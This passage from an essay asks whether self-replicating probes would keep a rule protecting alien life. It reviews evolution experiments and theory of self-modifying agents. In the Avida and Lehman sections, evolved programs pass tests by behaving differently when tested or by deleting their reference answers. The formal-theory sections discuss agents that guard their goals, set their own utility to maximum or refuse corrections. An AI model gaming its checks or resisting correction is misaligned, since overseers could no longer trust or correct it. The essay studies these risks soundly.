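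Competition may also ease once probes occupy every useful site. Hanson expects even a moderately developed oasis to be able to defend itself with fewer resources than an invasion would take. Sandberg argues that a defender can destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so an attacker gains nothing. If they are right, a probe without the criterion can no longer expand by taking its neighbours' sites. Rebuilding a factory at the same site still carries the risk *u*, but *s* no longer applies. At a loss rate of one in a million, the 200 rebuildings in a million years would remove the criterion from only 0.02 per cent of sites.

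Some colonists might also stay behind at each oasis when the seeds leave. Hanson thinks that selection at the frontier acts only weakly against this, because leaving a few colonists takes a tiny share of the resources. Those who stayed would hold their sites against later arrivals, so their habits would determine the region's character long after the front had passed. If they still had the criterion, they could protect any patients the front had left alive. In Hanson's model, these would mostly be on worlds too poor in resources for the fast-moving frontier colonists to mine.

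## Experiments with evolving programs and microbes

The population models calculate how fast a rule disappears for a given selective disadvantage *s*. Researchers can observe such losses directly in self-copying computer programs and engineered bacteria. In several experiments, the designers gave a replicator a feature they wanted its descendants to keep, much as the makers of a probe lineage would.

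### Robust programs against fast ones

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each program's genome is a string of simple instructions. Copying introduces mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes a 2001 experiment that started with 40 strains of self-copying programs. Each strain evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, for 1,000 at a higher one. In 12 of the 40 resulting pairs, the program from the low-rate population copied itself at least 50 per cent faster than its counterpart, and in two of those it was more than ten times faster. The researchers then had the programs in these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program always won at low rates, but the slower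 one drove it to extinction at high rates.

The slower programs won because more of their mutated offspring still worked. If a strain copies itself at speed σ, suffers μ mutations per copying on average, and a fraction α of mutations is fatal, it grows at the rate

σe^(−αμ).

In Wilke and Adami's example, strain A copies 10 per cent faster than strain B, but 40 per cent of A's mutations are fatal, compared with 20 per cent of B's. B overtakes A once the average number of mutations per copy, μ, exceeds ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48.

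*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) repeated the 12 contests and confirmed the effect. But it found that the original experiment had always given the programs in a pair the same randomly chosen starting priorities. With fresh priorities for each contest, the mutation rate at which the winner changed was higher in eight of the 11 pairs with a clear result, and averaged 2.0 mutations per copying instead of 1.4. A later Avida paper, *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, notes that researchers have since extended the result to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

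Robustness can therefore sometimes compensate for slow reproduction, so a robust lineage might be able to keep a criterion that slows its reproduction. But α in the formula lies between 0 and 1, so robustness can offset a difference in speed of at most about μ, which is very small for accurately copied probes. If one in a million copies of a probe's description contains an error, robustness can offset a selective disadvantage of at most one in a million. A year of watching at each site creates a disadvantage about a thousand times as large.

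This kind of robustness also protects only reproduction. Wilke and Adami report that programs seem to achieve it partly by giving up highly optimised functions. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds that simulated organisms can keep a faster but more delicate design if their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. In a probe, such separation would keep a fault in the mining program from damaging the criterion, but it would also let a probe with a faulty criterion go on mining and reproducing.

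### Programs that hardly evolve

A lineage might keep its criterion if its probes could not evolve at all. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, looked for such replicators among 3 billion random Avida programs, of which 170 could copy themselves. They evolved each of the 170 in ten runs of 1,000 generations, with a population of 3,600. Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness. They called the roughly 3 per cent that did not, some five programs, "evolutionarily sterile". The label overstates what they measured, because a program could change a good deal without doubling its fitness.

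They also tested whether the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long could evolve new abilities, specifically logical operations that the platform rewards with faster running. Over 10,000 generations, each did so in at least one of ten runs. The program that Avida's designers had written by hand did worst, gaining new abilities in only one run of ten. Deliberate design may therefore make a replicator less evolvable, although this one was not designed to resist evolution and it still evolved.

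In a completely sterile replicator, every possible mutation would prevent copying. Its descendants would all carry the original genome, since no altered copy could reproduce. Few machines would have this property naturally, because many bits in a probe's description, including those that encode the criterion, do not affect reproduction. Freitas and Merkle's activation key would create this property artificially by stopping construction whenever a checksum is wrong.

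One drawback, LaBar and colleagues point out, is that replicators that can use mutations to become fitter may outcompete one that cannot. A lineage that cannot adapt this way would face no such competition if it had the Galaxy to itself, but it might lose to a rival civilisation's evolving probes if it met them.

Some of their replicators also changed without outside interference. With the mutation rate set to zero, all the 8-instruction programs copied themselves exactly, but none of the longer ones did, because their faulty copying routines added or, more often, dropped instructions. If a probe's copying program had a fault of this kind, an error-correcting code would help only if something independent of that program checked the result.

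### Ofria's screen

Makers could have each parent test its offspring before releasing them, for example with the artificial mat that every new reader would have to recognise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried this kind of screen on his programs.

Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates, and he wanted to prevent them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test and then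 copied themselves quickly in the main population.

He next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary inputs. Speeds still rose, though more slowly, because programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability *p* on each occasion, it passes a single test with probability 1 − *p* and later benefits from the task with probability *p*. The chance of both is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Repeating the test would catch such programs, but a program that performed the task one time in 100 would still pass 100 tests 37 per cent of the time.

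Ofria finally succeeded by following each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have out-reproduced its ancestors. He could do this because a program's copying speed is observable whenever it reproduces. A probe's lineage may go thousands of generations without meeting a patient, and until one does, no one can observe whether its criterion works.

Evolution can also produce a reader that passes a test without examining what it is supposed to judge. In another case from the same collection, researchers evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its previous choice. Randomizing the order solved the problem. A probe's reader that passed its tests might similarly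 have evolved to respond to some regularity in the artificial mats, such as their shape or material.

An evolving program can also alter the standard it is tested against. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs to faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate. A probe lineage runs the same risk if it keeps its reference hash or test cases in memory that the tested program can alter.

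In these cases, mutation produced variants that behaved differently when tested, and the tests removed the others. None of the programs planned to deceive anyone. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, a scheme in which evolving robots pass through a training "nursery" and only those that perform their function well may reproduce. This would select for good performance in the nursery as well as for the function itself, and human operators would have to notice any difference between the two.

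### A reader that changed while the text did not

*Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture* (Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2017) describes the closest experimental parallel to a criterion whose text stays the same while its interpretation changes. The researchers built a version of von Neumann's machine in stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as molecules. When two strings bind, they run together as a program.

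A genome takes the place of von Neumann's tape, and a copier duplicates it. An expressor, which corresponds to his constructor, reads the genome and builds new copiers, expressors and payloads. The payload is the text HELLOWORLD. It does nothing, and it stands for whatever a machine does besides reproducing, such as applying a patienthood criterion.

The genome encodes each symbol of a machine as a three-letter word. The expressor looks up each word in a table it carries, where GEH, for example, stands for S, and adds the corresponding symbol to the string it is building. The genome also describes this table, so an expressor uses its own table to build the table of the next expressor.

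An altered table can reproduce itself in this way. Write *R*(*E*) for the expressor that *E* builds when it reads the original genome without error. The original expressor, *E*₀, builds another of the same kind:

*R*(*E*₀) = *E*₀.

In one run, an error during building produced an expressor *E*₁ with a slightly different table. It read the same genome and built a third kind, *E*₂, which then built more of itself:

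*R*(*E*₁) = *E*₂ and *R*(*E*₂) = *E*₂.

*E*₀ and *E*₂ worked equally well, and their numbers rose and fell at random until *E*₀ died out. The genome had not changed, yet its description of an expressor now meant *E*₂. The same thing happens in Thompson's compiler, but here no programmer arranged it.

Clark and colleagues ran the system 500 times, starting each run with 50 copiers, 50 expressors and 50 genomes. In 39 runs, a changed version of at least one string completely replaced the original while the system kept reproducing. In 16 of those 39, the final genome was identical to the initial one. Thirty-two of the replacements involved a new expressor, a new copier or both, although von Neumann had expected a machine with a mutated constructor or copier to be sterile.

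In one of the 16 cases, the payload changed as well. A copying error produced a faulty genome, from which *E*₀ built a faulty expressor. The faulty genome soon disappeared, but the new expressor's descendants decoded the payload's description in the original genome differently, and their version of the payload replaced HELLOWORLD. As with the probe that had the small image store, comparing genomes at the end of the run would not have revealed the change.

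Of the 16 cases, 12 began with an error in copying the genome. A parent that checked each new genome against an inherited hash would have prevented all 12 by discarding the faulty copy before anything could be built from it. The other four began with an error in building a machine from a correct genome, which no check on the genome's text can detect. These four cases in 500 occurred even though building errors were rare. The system miscopied one symbol in two million, and the three machines together have only about 400 symbols, so roughly one set of machines in 5,000 contained an error.

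A parent could test a lookup table or a decoder on every code word. The system that reads a patienthood criterion is harder to test and may also tolerate small changes better. Clark and colleagues suspect that their machines could change and still work because strings in stringmol can bind even when they match imperfectly. A neural network also usually gives some answer when its weights or inputs change slightly, whereas a strict program would be more likely to halt.

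All 500 runs ended in extinction, half of them within about 4.7 million time steps. Clark and colleagues attribute the extinctions to a growing variety of faulty strings, which could start when one misbuilt expressor misbuilt others, a process that resembles Orgel's error catastrophe.

The description of the useless HELLOWORLD payload did survive in every lineage's genome, because the expressor reads the genome from beginning to end and no simple mutation makes it skip one item. A probe's makers could use the same principle to keep the two sentences in place, but they would still have to ensure that something acted on them.

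Clark and colleagues recount attempts to run von Neumann's design in Avida and in Tierra, an older platform of the same kind. In both, mutants appeared that copied their own bodies directly instead of building from a description, and in Tierra they took over at any mutation rate above zero. Direct copying is easy for a program because its body is already a string of symbols. It would be much harder for a probe, which would have to measure every part of itself.

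### How fast bacteria lose a kill switch

Genetic engineers can give a microbe a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the cell under chosen conditions, such as escape from a factory. The switch benefits only the designers and usually slows the cell's growth slightly even when it is off. Cells with a mutation that disables the switch therefore tend to take over. Probes without a criterion that slows replication would tend to take over in the same way.

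Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, measured this in a soil bacterium whose switch was a toxin gene. They tried to preserve the gene by placing it inside one that the bacterium uses to make isoleucine, a nutrient it can also take from its surroundings. Two genes can share the same stretch of DNA because cells read DNA three letters at a time, so starting one letter later can produce a second protein. If the surroundings contain no isoleucine, a mutation that destroys the toxin gene may also starve the cell.

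They followed ten populations under each condition and recorded when more than a tenth of the cells could survive the switch.

| Toxin gene | Isoleucine supplied? | Generations until over 10% of cells escape |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Yes | about 37 |
| Overlapping | Yes | about 22 |
| Overlapping | No | about 113 in seven populations; not reached after 132 in three |

When the cells could get isoleucine elsewhere, the overlap gave no protection, and escapers rose from about one in a million to a tenth of the population in 22 generations. If selection alone caused the rise, the switch reduced a cell's offspring by about 40 per cent per generation. New mutations also contributed, so the true reduction was probably somewhat smaller. If the reduction were 0.1 per cent, as it is for the year of watching, selection would need about 11,600 generations to produce the same rise.

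When the bacteria had to make their own isoleucine, the switch lasted longer but also changed. Chlebek and colleagues sequenced one cell line from each of the ten populations. Three had lost the whole toxin gene, because it overlapped the end of the isoleucine gene, which turned out not to be essential. Tying a trait to something useful therefore protects the trait only if the part they share is necessary.

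The other seven cell lines still had a working toxin gene, but mutations in the genes that control it had probably lowered its output. The switch still stopped growth, though with some delay. These cells had kept the trait while reducing the burden it placed on them. Selection could likewise reduce the burden of applying a patienthood criterion while the rule stays in force, by favouring readers that watch each site for six months, and later those that watch for only three.

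*Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* (Kato and Mori, 2024) describes a much more stable design in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The switch uses a single gene. The cell needs a small amount of the gene's product, but a large amount kills it. Kato and Mori deleted the cell's ordinary copy of the gene, so a cell that lost the switch would die. Over about 300 generations, more than 99.997 per cent of cells kept a working switch. A strain that still had its ordinary copy lost the added one after 60 to 70 generations.

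Some cells escaped. In the two that Kato and Mori examined, mutations in the control region prevented the gene from reaching lethal output but still allowed the small amount that the cell needs. The two functions could therefore be separated, but such mutants never became common. The likely reason is that disabling the lethal function brings no advantage, since the low output is useful and the switch therefore burdens the cell very little while it is off. The cells' dependence on the gene prevented its loss, but this low burden probably did as much to preserve the lethal function.

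In a large population, even a very reliable safeguard fails somewhere. In *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, bacteria with one or more independent safeguards showed steady escape rates over 110 generations. The researchers then put about a billion cells into a litre of liquid that should have prevented their growth. In a strain with two safeguards, about one cell in 22 million could escape, so the flask held about 46 escapers from the start. These were multiplying within a day. A strain with three safeguards probably had no escapers at the start, but a population of them was growing after three days.

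*Biocontainment efficacy redefined* reports that combined safeguards can reduce escape to one cell in 10¹⁰, a hundredth of the limit suggested by the US National Institutes of Health. It also notes that a rate of zero may be impossible.

Kill switches often fail in the parts that control them. According to *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a paper on baker's yeast, switches that target essential genes resist mutation better, but mutations in their regulatory parts have still disabled them. The paper also notes that laboratories measure escape in different ways, which makes designs hard to compare. Short tests can also make a switch look more stable than it is. *SUPER* describes a switch in which sequencing found no mutations after eight days, but the sequencing was low-depth and would probably have missed mutants as rare as one in a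 million, their starting frequency in Chlebek's populations.

### Chance at the edge of a colony

Most of these experiments kept the cells well mixed, whereas probes would spread outwards from one star, so bacteria growing across a dish are a better model. In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, and let a drop of the mixture grow into a colony. The centre stayed mixed, but the growing edge soon separated into sectors, each of a single colour. Only cells near the edge have room to multiply outwards, so a few of them become the ancestors of all the cells farther out. Chance largely determined which colour filled each sector, since neither strain had an advantage.

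Loss of the criterion could spread through a wedge of the Galaxy in the same way even if *s* were zero. Chance can also end such a wedge early, because its borders wander and sometimes meet. The earlier estimate that one loss near home could eventually affect 6 per cent of the frontier therefore applies only to losses that survive their first generations, and many would not.

Harmful mutations also build up at the edge. Lars Bosshard and colleagues reported in 2017 that *E. coli* with a raised mutation rate grew more slowly after spreading across dishes for about 1,650 generations. Similar bacteria in well-mixed liquid accumulated fewer mutations and became fitter than their ancestors. Because the cells at each point on the edge have so few ancestors, an unfit cell that happens to be in front can leave more descendants than a fitter one behind it.

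This appears to contradict Hanson's claim that selection is most severe at the frontier, but the two cases differ in how many competitors can reach each new site. Hanson's oases launch vast numbers of seeds, which compete over long distances, whereas only the nearest cells compete in a colony. Chance tends to outweigh fitness differences smaller than about one divided by the number of competitors. If only ten probes could reach each new star, a fitness disadvantage of 0.1 per cent would make little difference at first, although a small bias can still add up over thousands of generations. Faulty copying or building would cause losses however many probes competed, and with few competitors selection would be less able to preserve even the parts that help a probe reproduce.

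### What protects conserved genes

Some biological sequences have lasted far longer than any probe lineage would need to. Histones are proteins around which plants, animals and fungi wind their DNA. One of them, histone H4, is a chain of 102 amino acids. The pea and cattle versions differ at only two of these, although the ancestors of plants and animals separated more than a billion years ago.

Accurate copying does not explain this. Several three-letter DNA sequences can code for the same amino acid, so some mutations alter a gene without altering its protein. Histone genes have accumulated many of these silent mutations, so their sequences have changed while their proteins have stayed nearly the same, the reverse of what happened in the stringmol runs.

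Natural selection has preserved histone H4, as it has preserved HOX genes. H4 touches DNA and other histones along much of its length, so most changes to it disrupt some contact. Yeast survives many single changes to its histones in the laboratory, but in a population of millions, selection can remove a variant over time even if its disadvantage is only one part in a hundred thousand. Selection would not preserve a patienthood criterion that lacked even so small an advantage, just as it does not preserve the toxin gene in bacteria supplied with isoleucine.

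The genetic code, which determines the amino acid each DNA word stands for, is life's counterpart to the reader. Nearly all organisms share it, because changing a word's meaning changes every protein whose gene uses that word. But Clark and colleagues note documented exceptions, in which organisms have come to translate some words differently. A reader that also served mining and navigation would be similarly protected, but only in the parts those tasks also use.

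### From microbes to coded memory

Mutation is far more frequent in these experiments than it would be in a well-designed probe. LaBar's programs mutated about once in every ten copies, so a line of descent would collect about 100 mutations over 1,000 generations if selection removed none. If one in a million copies of a probe's description contained an error, a line of 10,000 generations would collect only 0.01 errors on average. Adaptations that need several successive mutations, such as detecting a test and halting, would therefore be very unlikely to arise through copying errors.

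The comparison changes if we count mutations across the whole population. Each of LaBar's runs produced about 360,000 mutations, from 3,600 programs over 1,000 generations. That is only a few times the 100,000 faulty copies estimated earlier for a Galaxy-wide expansion at one error per million copies. Losing a criterion may take only one mutation, and a large expansion would produce many.

Evolving programs and bacteria also cannot notice that they have lost a trait. A cell that has lost its toxin gene cannot compare itself with its neighbours and restore the missing DNA. A probe could detect and repair such a loss if its designers had given it a checking program and it still had access to an intact copy of the criterion. A probe intelligent enough to understand the criterion might also defend it against faults its designers did not foresee, or it might conclude that the criterion was mistaken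 and rewrite it.

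## Formal theory of agents that rewrite themselves

A probe that can redesign itself and its offspring may keep the criterion on purpose if it chooses changes by predicting their consequences. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied when such an agent would keep or give up its goals.

### Judging a change by present goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its goals from change unless its designers counteract the tendency. When a system decides whether to change its goals, it uses its current goals to compare the outcomes of changing and not changing. A future version with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones, so the system would usually judge the change to be worse.

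Suppose the probe on the mats' moon values each offspring it builds at 1 and the digging-up of an inhabited moon at −100, whoever does the digging. It expects to build one offspring if it moves to another moon and two if it digs here. It could also delete the criterion from its program, after which it would no longer object to digging. By its present values, deleting the criterion and digging is worth −98, while keeping the criterion and leaving is worth 1, so the probe keeps the criterion.

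Stating the rule this way turns it into a number that the probe weighs against other numbers. Omohundro expects advanced systems to do this, and Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of one of his talks, gives his reason. A machine meant to play both chess and checkers must decide how much each matters, and a utility function can record the answer by assigning a number to every outcome. But with these numbers the probe would dig up the mats' moon if it expected more than 101 offspring from it. Unless the makers set the penalty above any possible gain, a lineage could preserve such values perfectly for millions of years and still break a rule they meant to be absolute.

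### What Everitt and colleagues proved

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a version of Omohundro's argument. At each step in its model, an agent takes an action with two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

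Let *u*₁ be the agent's present utility function, *u*₂ the one it will have at the next step, and so on, and let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the history up to each step. A "realistic" agent maximises the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …,

and it predicts the history from the policy it will really have after any rewriting. A "hedonistic" agent instead scores each step with the utility function it will have by then:

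*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + ….

An "ignorant" agent scores everything with *u*₁, but predicts that it will go on following its present policy however it rewrites itself. The table shows how each would score the probe's two options. (Everitt and colleagues use utilities between 0 and 1, but rescaling them does not change the choices.)

| Agent | Keep the criterion and leave | Delete the criterion and dig | Choice |
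|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | −98 | keeps it |
| Hedonistic | 1 | 2 | deletes it |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 | either |

The hedonistic probe deletes the criterion because it will then no longer count the ruined moon as a loss. It could do better still by giving itself a utility function that scores every history at 1. Its total would then be 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which no other plan can exceed. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. They warn that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a reward signal, can create the same incentive. The ignorant probe has no such incentive, but it might delete the criterion by accident because it expects to leave the moon alone either way.

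Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it chooses will also act optimally by its first utility function. If a new policy would act worse than the first after some possible observation, choosing it would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later choice of policy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof, which assumes that an agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain. The newer result also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

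The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every rewrite will do and that its observations do not depend on its rewrites. The small image store violates both assumptions. A parent that foresaw the effect of a ten-day comparison would reject the store, because its descendants would dig up moons that it wants them to leave alone. But a parent that can predict the effects of changing its goals could still overlook the effects of changing its camera, and for that change it would behave like the ignorant agent.

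The parent might even have a reason to fit the worse camera. If its values penalise digging only where it has *detected* a patient, it can avoid the penalty by failing to detect one. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The probe would then lose utility whenever it believed that a patient's moon was being dug up, and it would expect blinding itself beforehand to lead to that loss.

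The guarantee also covers only the situations that an agent's own choices lead to. A probe that never intends to dig on an inhabited moon calculates that it loses nothing if a redesign removes the instruction to stop digging when mats appear in the pit. If a fault in the mining program later starts the machines, the probe will no longer have that instruction to stop them.

Discounting weakens the protection against harm by distant descendants. Suppose γ reduces the weight of a loss by 0.1 per cent for every generation of delay. A moon that a descendant digs up 10,000 generations later then counts for −0.0045 instead of −100, so the first probe would accept a design with this delayed fault to gain a hundredth of an offspring. Later probes would give the harm more weight as it came closer, but they would already have inherited the fault.

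### A valued rule and an added restriction

The makers could leave the criterion out of the probe's values and enforce it with a separate program. Suppose the probe values only offspring, and the program blocks the miners whenever the reader finds a patient. Deleting the program raises the expected number of offspring from one to two, so a realistic probe will delete it if it can. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which designers add random exploration to an agent to help it learn. Exploration usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

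Locking the blocking program would not be enough, because the probe could build offspring without it. The restriction would also have to cover the design of offspring and of any machines they build in turn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a similarly recursive definition for a different property, the willingness to accept updates from a designer. A goal is recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates and has no incentive to create agents whose goals lack the same property. However, the paper provisionally assumes that the actions that would create unsuitable agents are known. A probe's makers would have to specify how to recognise those actions, which is much of the difficulty.

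Making the criterion part of the probe's values protects it from removal but also makes it harder to correct. If the makers discovered that the two-sentence criterion excluded beings that suffer but cannot act, and sent a better one by radio, a realistic probe would resist the change. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may also stop itself from learning if learning would alter its utility function. Corrections can fail even when a probe does not resist them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues, who found that rewrites that improve an agent's performance can weaken its ability to learn from later feedback.

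A probe will also protect values it acquired by accident. If a copying error removes the −100 from a new probe's utility function, the probe will regard its damaged values as its own. An intact neighbour might offer it the original criterion, but it would refuse, because accepting would reduce its expected offspring on the mats' moon from two to one. Any repair that depends on the probe's consent therefore has to be arranged before the fault. This is another reason for a parent to check the description against the first probe's hash before starting its offspring.

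### Löb's theorem

Everitt and colleagues' agents know the consequences of every rewrite, but a real probe would have to work them out. Under the strictest standard it could adopt, mathematical proof, it would build an offspring only after proving that the offspring would never dig up an inhabited moon. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that agents that follow this standard in the most straightforward way cannot approve successors like themselves, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their draft, explains that they wanted "tiling" agents, which would approve highly similar successors and so create a repeating pattern.

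In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs. Let *T* be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". The formula □*P* → *P* then states that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Löb showed that *T* can prove this formula only for statements *P* that it can already prove.

1. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, one can construct a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*. In effect, *L* states: "If *T* proves this sentence, then *P*."
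2. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*, since it can check its own proof. From *L* and □*L* it can derive *P*. So □*L* → □*P*, and *T* can carry out this argument itself.
3. Joining □*L* → □*P* to □*P* → *P* gives □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*. *T* has therefore proved *L*.
4. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can prove □*L*, and from □*L* → *P* it then derives *P*.

If *P* is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that *T* never proves 0 = 1. A system that could prove this about itself would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

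### Why a parent cannot approve its equal

Suppose a parent probe takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe, and it plans to build an offspring with the same rule and the same *T*. The parent cannot list the offspring's actions in advance, because the offspring will meet things the parent has never seen. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes this as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which says that an account of trust must allow for a successor whose choices nobody can predict.

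The parent knows only that its offspring will prove each action safe in *T* before taking it. To approve the offspring, the parent must infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe". That inference is □*P* → *P* for a statement *P* that the parent has not proved, so Löb's theorem rules it out. The parent could make the inference for actions it had already proved safe, but then it would have to do all of its offspring's thinking beforehand.

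The obstacle applies even if the offspring is identical to its parent, but only when the parent must justify making the copy. Von Neumann's copier, for example, avoids it by duplicating its tape without proving anything about it. The makers could exempt exact copies from the rule and require proof only for redesigns. A probe that followed the rule strictly would then copy itself but never approve an equally capable redesign.

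Adding an axiom that *T* is always right about itself would be far worse than leaving the obstacle in place, because by Löb's theorem the enlarged system could prove every statement, including that it is safe to dig up the mats.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. *T*₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and *T*₁ is *T*₀ with an added axiom for every statement *P*, "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P*". *T*₂ adds the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. A probe that reasons in *T*₅ can trust the proofs of an offspring that reasons in *T*₄, since no system has to prove its own soundness. After five approvals, however, a descendant has only *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor.

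Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, which replaces the countdown with a number κ whose value no agent knows. A predecessor accepts what its successor proves about κ as true of κ − 1. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses the objection that such a chain must also be finite in effect, because some agent would eventually discover that κ was too small. The reply is that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build a successor.

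### A countdown for a lineage of known depth

A finite chain of successively weaker systems is unattractive for an AI meant to improve itself indefinitely, but it would work quite well for a probe lineage whose depth the makers know. A lineage that will copy itself 10,000 times could start with *T*₁₀₀₀₀. One general rule generates the axioms of every system, so the probe needs to store only that rule and its current level.

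The makers would have to allow for redesigns as well as copies. If each probe rewrites its own program once a year during a 1,000-year generation, a lineage of 10,000 generations needs about 10 million levels, which a 24-bit counter can hold. A 30-bit counter could hold a billion levels, enough for about a billion years at one rewrite a year.

The later probes would lose very little reasoning power. *T*₀ is already strong enough for nearly all the mathematics that mining and navigation are likely to require, and the higher levels mainly add the ability to trust other systems. The higher levels are also no riskier than *T*₀, because if everything *T*₀ proves is true, the axioms that *T*₁ adds are true as well, and so on up the chain.

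When the counter reaches zero, the lineage must stop redesigning itself, or stop reproducing if the makers also required proof for exact copies. In the second case, the counter would also cap the number of generations, like the limit Ellery mentions. A fault that reset the counter could defeat it, so the counter would need the same protection as the criterion.

The content of the proofs is therefore a bigger problem than the limited number of steps. A parent can prove that its offspring's program will never start the miners when the reader reports a patient. To prove that the reader will report the mats, it would first need mathematical definitions of patients, brine, cameras and the mats' slow withdrawal. Demski and colleagues do not require the hardware to stay the same, provided that it runs the software faithfully. In a probe lineage, worn tools and substituted parts put that condition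 in doubt.

### When changing goals is rational

An agent that judges by its present goals can still have good reason to change them if others respond to what its goals are. Suppose a rival lineage plans to dig up ten inhabited moons and offers to spare them if the probe deletes its criterion. If the probe's present values count each ruined moon as an equal loss, it should accept if it trusts the rival and expects its own descendants to dig up fewer than ten such moons as a result of the deletion.

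Threats can have the same effect. The probe might try to protect inhabited moons by threatening to destroy the factory of any probe that digs on one. But an attack would use up material and not restore the mats, so once a moon was ruined, the probe would have no reason to carry out the threat. A rival that understood this would ignore the threat. The probe could make it credible by rewriting itself to value revenge and letting the rival inspect its program. All its descendants would then inherit a goal their makers never chose.

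Demski and colleagues note that an agent following either of the two most popular decision theories would not carry out a costly threat or punishment once the moment arrives. Under updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent instead does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. An updateless probe could therefore carry out its threat without coming to value revenge. For the same reason, it might refuse to give in to a threat if a reputation for refusing would have kept rivals from making threats.

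The theorems do not cover these cases. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations do not depend on how it has rewritten itself, which is false when a rival inspects its program. Demski and colleagues assume "fairness", meaning that an agent's success depends on its behavior and not on its program. A rival that rewards the deletion itself violates this assumption.

When resources are scarce, it can also be rational to give up part of what a criterion covers. Suppose the smaller image store saves enough material each generation to build a hundredth of an offspring, and a probe has one chance in 100,000 of meeting a patient too slow for the ten-day comparison. The saving is worth 0.01 and the expected harm is 0.001, so by its own values the probe should put the smaller store into the description, and all its descendants would agree. Every later probe in that line will then misjudge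 the mats, even though no goal has changed.

### New concepts and old words

Everitt and colleagues' utility functions all take the same kind of input, a history of actions and observations drawn from a fixed list. A parent can therefore compare its utility function with its offspring's on each history. If the offspring describes the world in different terms, the parent has to translate between the two descriptions before it can compare the functions.

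*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of its environment must use a model small enough to fit inside that environment. Such a model leaves things out, and a successor with more computing power or better instruments may replace it. Suppose the first probe's model divides the contents of the brine into organisms and everything else, while a descendant's model describes the whole vent as a network of chemical reactions with no sharp boundaries. The descendant inherits the words "any system that accepts a loss", but its model does not determine whether the system is one mat, the colony or the vent. If the descendant chooses the vent, it may find no loss, because other mats absorb what one mat gives up.

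A parent probe could apply its old criterion of moral status to a new model of the world by translating each state in the new model into a state in the old one. But many translations agree on every case the lineage has encountered and disagree on cases it has not, and the parent's goals provide no basis for choosing among them. Copying the criterion's wording exactly does not settle the choice, and neither does sincerely wanting to preserve its meaning.

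### Recent work on trusting a successor

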